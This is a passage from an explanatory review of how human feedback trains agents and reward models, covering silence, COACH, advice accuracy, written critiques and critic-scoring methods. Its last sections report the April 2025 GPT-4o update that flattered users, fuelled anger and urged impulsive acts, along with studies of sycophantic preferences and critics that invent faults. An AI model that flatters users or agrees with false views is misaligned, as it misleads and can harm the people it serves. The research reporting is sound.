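| Teacher | Silent after a correct action | Silent after a mistake | Chance that left is correct after one silence | After two |
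|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 20% | 90% | 18% | 5% |
| Mostly scolds | 90% | 20% | 82% | 95% |
| Equally silent about both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The 18% comes from 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), because the agent considered both possibilities equally likely beforehand. Two silences make it almost certain that left is wrong if they come from one teacher, and right if they come from the other.

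The agent usually has to infer the teacher's habit too. If it has good evidence that ten earlier moves were correct and ten were mistakes, and the teacher praised eight of the correct ones and scolded one mistake, it can estimate the 20% and 90% in the top row. At the start, though, it lacks that evidence. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* uses expectation maximization. The algorithm estimates which behaviour the teacher probably wants, uses that to estimate the teacher's habits, then revises the first estimate, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

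The paper reports that interpreting silence accurately can significantly speed up learning. With the praising teacher in the table, an agent that ignores silence gets no information from 90% of its mistakes, while one that interprets silence learns something from every move. The paper's user studies also found that people use a variety of training strategies, so no single rule for silence would suit everyone.

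One weakness of the method is that it assumes a teacher's habits stay fixed. A teacher who praises at first may stop once the agent has clearly mastered an action. An algorithm that has learned to treat her silence as disapproval would then count it as evidence against the action, even though she thinks the agent has mastered it.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how well the learner has been doing. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (generous praise).

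The dog's movements were fixed in advance. Some participants twice saw a "bad" dog walk straight through the green squares, some saw an "alright" dog take a detour around them, and others saw a "good" dog take the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback on its first step:

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
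|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the same step in a dog that had been bad and punish it in the others. The bad and alright groups differed by about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large. The alright and good groups did not differ to a statistically significant degree, so the experiment does not show that feedback falls steadily as earlier performance rises. Participants had also been told before training that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", and the label may have influenced them as much as the behaviour did.

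Average feedback was negative in two of the three groups, which complicates the idea that people simply prefer to praise. These results may also help explain the cake experiment. The robot started knowing nothing, so almost any useful action was an improvement and might have seemed worth a reward.

Earlier studies had found that teachers give less feedback as training goes on. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that tired teachers would also give less, so they designed an experiment in which the sign of the feedback could change. In the cake game, however, feedback became more frequent over the first three quarters of training, apparently because teachers realised that it was working.

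### How COACH treats fading praise

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles what reinforcement-learning researchers call the advantage of an action. If *Q*(*a*) is the total future reward the agent can expect after action *a*, and *V* is what it can expect on average from its current behaviour, the advantage is

*A*(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) − *V*.

Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. A dog that crosses the green squares 90% of the time and takes the detour 10% of the time has an average of 0.6, so the detour has an advantage of 5.4. As the dog improves, its average rises and the advantages change:

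| Current behaviour | Average | Feedback on the detour | Feedback on the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% green squares, 10% detour | 0.6 | +5.4 | +9.4 |
| 50% detour, 50% shortest route | 8.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| 10% detour, 90% shortest route | 9.6 | −3.6 | +0.4 |

Praise for the detour turns into criticism, and praise for the shortest route fades almost to nothing because the dog is already doing the right thing. An algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed reward would misinterpret both changes. If it last received +5.4 for the detour and now receives +0.4 for the shortest route, it could rate the detour higher and go back to it.

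COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues developed, uses each signal to adjust the policy directly instead of storing it as the value of an action. After action *a*, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × *f* × ∇π(*a*) / π(*a*),

where *f* is the teacher's feedback, π(*a*) is the probability of the action, ∇π(*a*) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability, and α is the learning rate. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing.

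Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, and α is 0.1. In a standard policy with one adjustable preference for each action, a reward of 4 raises the chosen action's probability from 50% to 60%. If the teacher later gives the same action a reward of only 1, its probability rises again, to 62%. Fading praise therefore still strengthens the behaviour, but more slowly.

Under this formula, if a teacher generously adds the same amount *c* to her feedback on every action in a given situation, the agent's average update doesn't change. Averaged over the agent's choices, the extra change is *c* times the sum of ∇π(*a*) over all actions, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Her generosity can still make individual updates noisier, and it doesn't cancel out if she inflates praise but not punishment, or is kinder about some actions than others.

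MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the teacher's feedback equals the advantage on average. This condition is hard to meet because a real teacher can't see the agent's probabilities and has to guess them from its behaviour. The dog experiment shows that people's feedback changes in roughly the right direction, but not that its size matches the advantage.

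### A robot that forgot what it had learned

The researchers compared COACH with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds, and one of the researchers trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, using signals of +1, +4 and −1. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that required combining skills.

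TAMER also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. This happened because TAMER treats feedback as an example of the correct value. If the rapid rewards had added up to 10 for staying and 5 for moving, a new reward of 1 would lower the estimate for staying, and the robot would move once that estimate fell below 5.

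The experiment demonstrates the fault convincingly, but it is a weak comparison of COACH and TAMER. The only trainer was one of COACH's inventors, who knew which strategies the algorithm could use. One of the two failed tasks also depended on a +4 signal that rewarded a long series of past actions, a kind of signal TAMER doesn't allow.

The same habit could affect scores for language models. Raters used to a weak model might give an answer 4 out of 5, then give an equally good answer 3 after months with a better model. A reward model trained on both batches would have two different targets for the same quality. Asking raters to compare answers directly should reduce this problem, as it does when some raters are lenient and others severe.

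### Rewards as messages

Teachers let their praise fade, they use rewards to point to the next object, and their silences carry meaning, all of which suggests that they use feedback to communicate. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that the alternative view, that a reward is an incentive, seems natural, since organisms generally tend to repeat what brings them something good and avoid what brings them something bad. On that view, a careful teacher would check that her rewards together encourage the behaviour she wants.

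*Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) reports that later experiments by Ho's group found that people kept using feedback to communicate even when the agent was simply maximising reward. A teacher guiding a robot along a corridor may keep signalling "good step" and "not that way" while the robot paces back and forth to collect points. Asking teachers to be stricter might stop one such loop, but a more reliable remedy is an algorithm that treats their feedback as evidence of what they want.

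### Correct advice and frequent advice

Researchers can't easily control how many mistakes human teachers make, so several groups have used programs as teachers instead. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) simulated a robot that had to wipe a table while moving a cup out of the way. A trained agent sometimes told the robot which action to take, so the feedback was corrective rather than evaluative.

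The researchers varied how often the teacher gave advice, how often the learner followed it, and the share of advice that was correct, which they call consistency. This differs from a rater's consistency in giving the same label twice, because a teacher who repeats the same mistake counts as inconsistent here.

The correctness of advice mattered far more than its frequency. When learners received advice on a quarter of their steps and 75–80% of it was correct, they did little better than learners without a teacher. When 95% was correct, they did about as well as with perfect advice. Perfect advice helped a lot even when learners followed only a quarter of it. More frequent advice brought no clear gain, and at 75% correctness it made results slightly worse.

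The threshold may be so high because one wrong move in this task could end the attempt with a penalty of −1. In a task with 20 steps and advice on five of them, the chance that all five pieces of advice are right is 24% if the teacher is right 75% of the time, and 77% if she is right 95% of the time. With advice on all 20 steps, even the more accurate teacher makes no errors only 36% of the time. A wrong preference label normally does less damage, because training averages over thousands of labels, so the 95% figure is not a target for raters.

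The agent that earned the most reward in its own training had nearly always taken the shorter of two routes, so it had little useful advice for learners who ended up on the other route. An agent that had earned less reward but had more even experience of both routes taught them faster and to a higher standard. Human experts may have the same limitation when they judge responses outside their specialty, though this experiment didn't involve people.

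Frequency can matter when the advice is mostly sound. Harnack and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to reach a target, with a teacher that undid a move if it took the hand further away. They varied the share of moves that the teacher checked from 0 to 99%, training 20 agents at each level. The table shows how checking 99% of moves changed the failure rate, in percentage points, compared with no teacher:

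| Robot arm | Early in training | Best result reached |
|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | −20 | −4 |
| NAO, 4 joints | −50 | +3 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | +11 | −4 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | +11 | +2 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | +9 | −2 |

With constant checking, one arm gained a large early advantage that later disappeared, while other arms learned slowly at first and ended up slightly better. The researchers suggest that a teacher who prevents nearly every mistake can make practice too easy, because the agent rarely encounters the bad positions it has to escape when tested alone. They found no checking frequency that was best for every arm and stage of training. On the KUKA arm with two joints, raising the frequency in stages from 0 to 50% and then 99% produced fast early learning and a good final result.

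### Six types of feedback compared

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared reward models trained on different kinds of feedback. They used ten simulated tasks, including walking, running and driving, whose true rewards they knew. A program turned those rewards, or the behaviour of expert agents, into six types of feedback:

| Type | What the simulated teacher supplied | How the reward model learned from it |
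|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a short clip of behaviour | Predict the score |
| Comparison | Which of two clips earned more reward | Bradley-Terry model |
| Demonstration | A clip of an expert agent | Prefer it to random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's better attempt from the same starting point | Prefer it to the original clip |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar situations and actions | Predict the reward |
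| Descriptive preference | Which of two such groups has the higher reward | Bradley-Terry model |

The researchers trained each reward model on 10,000 examples of one feedback type, then trained a new agent on its scores. With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best on a swimming task. In many tasks, other feedback types matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice for language models.

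As more random errors were added, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward, while those trained on descriptions were more stable. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that it worked like label smoothing, by stopping the model from relying too much on tiny differences between clips.

Descriptions probably did well partly because the feedback was simulated. The program had access to the true average reward for each of thousands of groups of situations, which no human teacher could supply. The study also used the same number of examples for every feedback type, although a person can compare two clips far faster than she can demonstrate a skill. Unlike the teachers in the human experiments, the simulated teachers didn't favour praise, use silence to send a message or lower their feedback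 as the agent improved.

A reward model that closely matched the true reward did not always produce a good agent. In one task with a four-legged robot, the match was close but the agents performed poorly. In a task with a humanoid robot, agents came near expert level despite a weaker match, especially when the reward model had learned from demonstrations. Developers who choose a feedback type by the reward model's accuracy alone could therefore pick one that produces worse agents.

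Metz and colleagues also averaged the scores of all six reward models. The average matched the best single feedback type on a running task but helped little on a walking task. They name language models and feedback from real people as next steps. For text, a correction would be a rewritten answer, and a description might be a general rule such as "don't flatter the user". Either would take a rater longer than choosing between two responses.

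## Experiments with written critiques as training data

Explaining what is wrong with an answer, or rewriting it, takes a rater longer than choosing between two answers. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how developers use the text, because the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only which answer the rater preferred.

### One rejected response, four comments

Recall the ten-year-old's question about the sky. The rater rejects Response B, which opens with a compliment, compares light to bouncing balls and wrongly claims that sunsets are red because the sun cools down. She could record her choice in any of these ways:

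| What the rater records | What a model can learn about B |
|---|---|
| "A is better." | Something about B is worse. It could be the compliment, the comparison, the length or the sunsets. |
| "A is better. B is friendly and engaging." | B's tone probably wasn't the problem, but the reason is still missing. |
| "A is better. B is wrong about sunsets." | The claim about sunsets cost B the comparison. |
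| "A is better. B is wrong about sunsets, which are red because evening light crosses more air." | The fault, and the text that would repair it. |

A reward model trained only on preference labels has to use thousands of other pairs to infer why raters rejected an answer. If the rejected answers often open with a compliment, the model may learn to penalise compliments and overlook false claims. A written critique that names the fault removes this ambiguity.

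The correction lets a developer replace only the false sentence in B and train on a new comparison, between the corrected version and the original. Both versions contain the compliment and the bouncing balls, so neither of those features can be the reason the corrected version is better.

### What raters were told to write

In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a model at Meta to critique other models' answers. They gave expert reviewers a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the candidate contained any errors, so reviewers could reply that it had none. One expert reviewed each example, at a quoted price of $8, and 1,317 examples passed quality checks. The team dropped comments about redundancy and consistency with the context because it found them unhelpful.

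The Shepherd team also collected critiques from Stack Exchange and Reddit. They accepted replies that suggested improvements to a largely accurate answer. They also accepted replies that pointed out an inaccuracy in a wrong answer, but only if the reply had a higher vote score than the answer. This rule screens out many mistaken objections, but it would also exclude a correct objection that few people noticed.

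NVIDIA collected critiques on a much larger scale for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the successor to HelpSteer2. The researchers recruited over 7,000 raters and asked for comments of 2 to 10 sentences. Each comment had to open by calling the response not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful. Raters commented on two responses to the same prompt and could review both before finalising their feedback, which the researchers say prevents overly harsh comments on minor issues.

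Three to five raters commented on each response, and NVIDIA kept the three comments whose overall verdicts agreed most. It kept three instead of one partly because different people notice different problems. If those three verdicts still disagreed widely, it dropped the item from the data for its feedback model. In early batches, when one rater called a response slightly helpful and four others called it perfect, the one who disagreed had usually made a mistake. Still, this filter may be riskier for comments than for scores, since the one severe rater might be the only one who ran the code.

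### Training on revised answers

Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues trained a model on answers revised in response to written feedback. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as one of the inspirations for its own method. In the sky example, the model would receive the question, Response B and the comment about sunsets, and write a corrected answer. Training the model on the question and the corrected answer would then make it more likely to get sunsets right the first time.

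HelpSteer3 trained one model to write feedback on responses and another to edit responses using that feedback. The feedback model learned from comments about 81,642 responses. For the edit model, a separate group of raters revised 14,461 responses by following the comments. This editing set left out responses that most raters had called perfect, because they had nothing to fix, and those that most had called unhelpful, because they needed a complete rewrite.

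Some human editors ignored the comments and followed their own ideas. Their edits shortened responses by an average of 122 characters, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. Edits that followed the comments added an average of 33 characters. Human edits leave most of a response unchanged, so an edit model trained to imitate them often copied the whole response. To reduce both problems, the team trained the model to prefer good edits to bad ones and to unchanged copies.

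In March 2025, NVIDIA's complete system, using 70-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family, scored 92.7 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts. DeepSeek R1 scored 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview 90.4. But NVIDIA's system generated many drafts, comments and edits for each prompt, so these scores don't show how much of its result came from human critiques and how much from extra computation.

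*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence that the quality of a critique affects the revision. It tested 35 language models on nine kinds of task and scored their critiques against references that GPT-4 had drafted and human experts had corrected. Critiques with higher scores consistently led to better revisions. Those models are now obsolete, but a recent experiment suggests why the result might still hold.

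Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, gave models up to five attempts at a task and varied the feedback after each failure. On a benchmark of specialist reasoning, they counted how many of the requirements missed at first the models met in their best later attempt. Five models each tried 30 tasks:

| Feedback after a failed attempt | Missed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| None, with each attempt starting afresh | 36.5% |
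| A statement that the attempt failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model without the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model with the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Critiques helped only when the critic had information that the other model lacked. The experiment's design explains part of the large gain, because a critic with the grading criteria can pass them on. But the third row is a reason for caution when collecting critiques, since a rater without the relevant expertise may be in much the same position as the uninformed critic.

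A model that can find its own mistakes may need to be told only that its answer is wrong. On two coding benchmarks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its code had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 percentage points compared with independent attempts. These experiments varied the feedback models received during a task but didn't train them, so they show which comments lead to better revisions but not what a model would learn from those revisions.

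Revisions also need checking before they become training data. In the same study, an AI judge classified 842 revisions as addressing all of the feedback (44%), some of it (34%) or none of it (22%). Many revisions that addressed all of it still failed because they broke something that had been right. A developer who automatically labeled every revision "better" would train on some false preferences.

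### Reward models that write before they score

Critiques can also help reward models score responses. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to write a critique of a response, then produce a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. For Response B, the critique might mention the false claim about sunsets, and the score could then reflect it. The model can also write several critiques and average their scores, so that one poor critique has less effect.

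On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models choose the better of two responses, this method improved accuracy over ordinary reward models of the same size by 4.65 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 5.84 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. Ankner and colleagues also argue that a critique can reflect several people's preferences, whereas an ordinary reward model represents the average. The RewardBench results don't test that claim, because only one response in each pair is labeled correct.

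A model can learn from its own critiques if developers select the good ones. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (2025) describes a method that generates critiques, filters them for quality, and trains one model to produce both critiques and scores. The method improved accuracy by 3.7% to 7.3% over standard reward models and AI judges.

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) proposes adding AI-written critiques to the examples that a reward model learns from. The critiques explicitly discuss the quality of each response and are meant to make the reward model less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the data.

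### Rewarding the right reasons

Some reward models are language models that write a comparison of two responses and then choose the better one. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever it chooses the response that the human rater preferred. Because there are only two options, the model is often rewarded even when its written reasons are bad.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3 to measure how often a model chooses the right response but writes a flawed critique. When they chose the right response, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a flawed critique 26% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 34% of the time. Both models are now old. Another AI model judged a critique flawed if it overlapped too little with the human rater's main arguments, so a sound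 critique that raised different points could count as flawed. However, these judgments matched the researchers' own on 92% of 49 critiques they had labeled.

Their training method, RM-NLHF, adds a bonus when the model chooses correctly and its main arguments overlap enough with the rater's. Few preference datasets contain human critiques, so a second model learns from HelpSteer3 to predict the bonus for other data. When the researchers instead gave the bonus only where human critiques existed, the results were worse than with no bonus.

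Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use a stricter comparison. They split each rater's explanation into separate points and discard the generic ones. The AI judge lists its own reasons, and each of these can match at most one of the rater's points. The reward is zero if the judge chooses the wrong response. Otherwise it is the average precision of the list, which is higher when the matching reasons come early:

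average precision = (sum of the precision at each match) / (number of points the rater made).

For example, a rater might make two points and the judge might give three reasons. If the first and third reasons match the rater's points, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to choose winners that contradicted its own reasons.

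EnGRICH, Li and colleagues' method, uses human critiques to learn what a good critique should mention. Its training data has 12,000 response pairs from HelpSteer3 with critiques and 48,000 pairs from other datasets that record only which response was preferred. One model writes a checklist for each pair, and another checks the judge's critique against it. If all of the judge's attempts choose the wrong response, it receives feedback on which points it missed or got wrong, but not on which response should win, and tries again. A successful second attempt becomes training data, much as in Scheurer's method.

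All three methods beat training on choices alone in their inventors' experiments. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method and model | Test | Choices only | Choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qwen3-30B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qwen3-30B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| RM-NLHF, Qwen 7B | Average of seven benchmarks | 61.6 | 63.4 |
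| EnGRICH, Qwen3-4B | Average of seven benchmarks | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| EnGRICH, Gemma3-12B | Average of seven benchmarks | 67.4 | 70.3 |

The RM-NLHF paper reports its average as 64.8%, but that figure leaves out one of the seven benchmarks. Including that benchmark reduces the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9.

The two earlier methods did less well when Li and colleagues tested them. On Qwen3-4B, RM-NLHF averaged 66.3% and the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* averaged 65.9%, about the same as training on choices alone. On Gemma3-12B, both did slightly worse than that baseline. These tests may understate the earlier methods, because researchers have little incentive to get the best results from a rival method and the models were mostly smaller than in the original experiments. Even so, the benefit of human reasons seems to depend heavily on how training uses them.

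The method in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* needs a human critique for every pair, so its model was trained on only 12,000 pairs, yet it matched a model trained on 60,000 choices. The critiques may have made up for the smaller number of pairs, or the extra 48,000 pairs may have added little. Training a model on only the choices from the same 12,000 pairs would show whether the extra pairs mattered.

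Simply imitating raters' critiques is unreliable. It lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 62.9% to 61.4% but raised Gemma3-12B's from 63.1% to 65.2%. With EnGRICH, by contrast, Qwen3-4B kept improving as the number of human critiques rose from zero to 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000, even though the total number of pairs stayed the same.

Policies trained with these reward models also improved. A policy trained with the reward model from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* scored 69.1% on creative writing in a newer version of Arena Hard, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the choices-only reward model. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error. Four AI judges preferred the RM-NLHF policy's answers 52% of the time on average and the comparison policy's 39%, and called the rest ties. AI judges may favor some of the same qualities as the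 reward models, so a comparison by people would be more convincing.

### Tone and information

Reward models trained only on choices tend to praise responses. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, the share of an AI judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% after. When the reward also depended on the reasons, the share fell to 0.05%. The RM-NLHF paper reports a similar pattern in its judges' vocabulary. The judge trained only on choices used more words such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful", while the one trained with human critiques more often used "incorrect", "unrelated" and "unusable".

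The experiments don't show that criticism teaches a model more than praise. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* removed generic statements from the human explanations before training, so "B is engaging" could never earn a reward. A specific criticism, such as "B is wrong about sunsets", could earn one, but a specific compliment, such as "A correctly explains why blue light scatters", could have earned just as much.

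None of the experiments described here varies praise and criticism while holding the information constant. A suitable test would need comments like these about Response B:

| | Vague | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "A lovely answer." | "The bouncing balls are vivid, and the ending will be right once it explains that sunsets are red because evening light crosses more air." |
| Harsh | "A sloppy answer." | "Vivid bouncing balls don't rescue this. The ending is wrong: sunsets are red because evening light crosses more air." |

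The existing experiments mostly compare vague praise with specific criticism, so tone and information change together. Comparing specific praise with specific criticism would isolate tone, and comparing vague and specific comments with the same tone would isolate information.

In ordinary data, the effect of criticism is hard to separate from the effect of detail because critical comments usually contain more information that a model can use. A rater who finds no faults may have little to add. NVIDIA removed from its editing data any comments that called a response perfectly helpful, because they suggested no improvements. In the same dataset, comments on code averaged 519 characters, compared with 339 for comments on multilingual responses. The researchers think that raters who checked code had more concrete problems to report.

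The effect of tone probably also depends on the training method. If a grader reduces each critique to a list of points, the two specific comments in the table should produce nearly the same reward. A feedback model trained to imitate raters, however, would copy their tone as well as their points.

Yen and colleagues come close to testing feedback style separately from information. Some of their critics gave direct instructions and others asked probing questions, and both groups had the grading criteria. But the results they highlight use different models for different styles, so those results don't show which style worked better.

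### Critics that invent faults

A critic asked to find faults may invent one when the answer is already right. A model that revises its answer to fix the invented fault will make the answer worse, and training on the revision would teach it the mistake.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect. The Shepherd paper warns that critiques on public forums sometimes challenge true statements. Lan and colleagues found that good responses were harder to critique well than poor ones, which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. In a hypothetical example, a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 80% of its objections are justified, but if only one in ten is wrong, that share falls to 31%, even though the critic's error rates are unchanged.

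Some models often make the opposite mistake. According to the Shepherd team, Alpaca, an early chatbot model based on LLaMA, tended to give positive feedback on every response, including wrong ones. Telling a critic to be more positive would therefore replace one kind of error with another.

The reward formulas in the 2026 experiments don't all discourage invented faults. Suppose a rater named two faults and an AI judge names both of them, along with four that don't exist. RM-NLHF measures overlap with F1, which combines the share of the rater's points that the judge found with the share of the judge's points that match the rater's. It gives its bonus only if F1 is above 0.5. EnGRICH also uses a form of F1, but counts only the points on its checklist. If the judge still chooses the right response, the scores for its reasons are:

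| Reasons the judge lists | RM-NLHF | *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two real faults | 1.00, bonus | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two real faults, then four invented ones | 0.50, no bonus | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four invented faults, then two real ones | 0.50, no bonus | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Average precision is not affected by anything after the last match, and EnGRICH's score is not affected by claims that aren't about a point on the checklist. RM-NLHF is stricter on this point, but it would still give the full bonus to a critique that lists two real faults and three invented ones. Under any of these methods, the judge can lose its whole reward because of an invented fault, but only if that fault leads it to choose the wrong winner.

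Several methods address the problem of false objections earlier. Shepherd's instructions allowed reviewers to report no errors, and reviewers saw the correct answer beside each candidate, which made false objections less likely. On the team's 7-point scale for evaluating critiques, a critique scored 2 if it called a correct answer wrong and at least 4 if its verdict was correct. In mathematics, DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a second model to check the critic and penalise invented errors.

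The training data for HelpSteer3's feedback model included responses that raters considered perfect, so the model could learn to report no faults. The edit model's training data had no such examples, and part of its training taught it to prefer an edit to an unchanged copy. If the feedback model reports a fault that isn't there, the edit model will therefore probably change the response anyway.

Checking a critic is harder when the task has no answer key. A developer could penalise the critic for reporting any fault that the human rater didn't mention, but this would also penalise it for reporting real mistakes that the rater missed.

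## Observations of user ratings and paid raters in deployed systems

In April 2025, OpenAI began using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. The update changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

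### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version.

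OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Changes to a reward that are harmless separately can cause harm together, as this invented example shows. Suppose the existing rewards score a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. If the developers add one new signal and give it 15% of the total weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.85 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.08. If they add both at 15% each, the flattering answer leads by 0.30 × 0.6 − 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.04, and training pushes the model towards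 flattery.

OpenAI similarly believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI still calls these ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also found that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

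The timing makes it fairly clear that the update caused the flattery, especially as the earlier version gave more balanced responses. To isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them and compare the two models, which it does not report doing.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model. The company looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses and how they used the product, and the results were good. But the test measured the wrong thing, because if people like flattery, a test that counts thumbs-up ratings will favour the same behaviour as a reward that counts them.

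Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because users had reacted positively. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, as quoted on its community forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A reporter for Fortune (2025) described such a change. ChatGPT had called the reporter's ideas for an outline "amazing" and "a game-changer". The reporter enjoyed the praise at first, but then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate. A thumbs-up given in the first few minutes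 would not have reflected that later doubt.

Some of the approval may have lasted, however. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's original post on the episode, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality can't suit all of them. The average of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be the same for a model that everyone mildly likes and one that delights some users and irritates others.

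### Agreeable answers and correct answers

Researchers knew before the GPT-4o update that human judgments could favor answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincingly written answer that agrees with a user's mistaken view over a correct answer. It also found that responses matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred in existing preference data.

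The pattern in existing data is weaker evidence of bias than the direct comparison with correct answers. A response may agree with a user because the user is right, in which case raters should prefer it. The direct comparison rules out this explanation because the agreeable answer is known to be false.

Users and paid raters may also reward flattery for different reasons. A user who clicks thumbs-up on "What a clever question!" is the one being complimented, whereas a paid rater is reading a compliment to someone else and may find it easier to ignore, particularly if instructed to mark flattery down. But the rater may know less about what the user wanted, and neither can penalise a false claim they don't notice.

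### What users write in conversations

Users also give feedback in their next message, for example by writing "that's not what I asked" or correcting a date. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used an AI model to find such comments in public collections of English conversations. They sorted complaints into four kinds: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake and correcting it, pointing out a mistake without correcting it, and asking for clarification. They removed a fifth category, praise, because they were studying how feedback helps a model repair a response.

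An AI model classified only 47.9% of the remaining feedback as applicable to everyone who asked the same question, and the rest as personal. If someone requests a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the comment is useful in that conversation, but a reward model trained on it could learn that pasta recipes in general should be vegan. A human checker agreed with 86% of the 165 classifications they reviewed, so filtering out personal feedback this way removes much of the problem but still misclassifies some comments.

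To find out whether the general comments helped, the researchers asked two models to revise the same responses with and without them. The larger model was Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller was Qwen3-8B. The test used 1,000 responses from real conversations and 2,000 in which the researchers had planted an error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail. For planted errors, an AI model also wrote the "user" feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint:

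| Model and data | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
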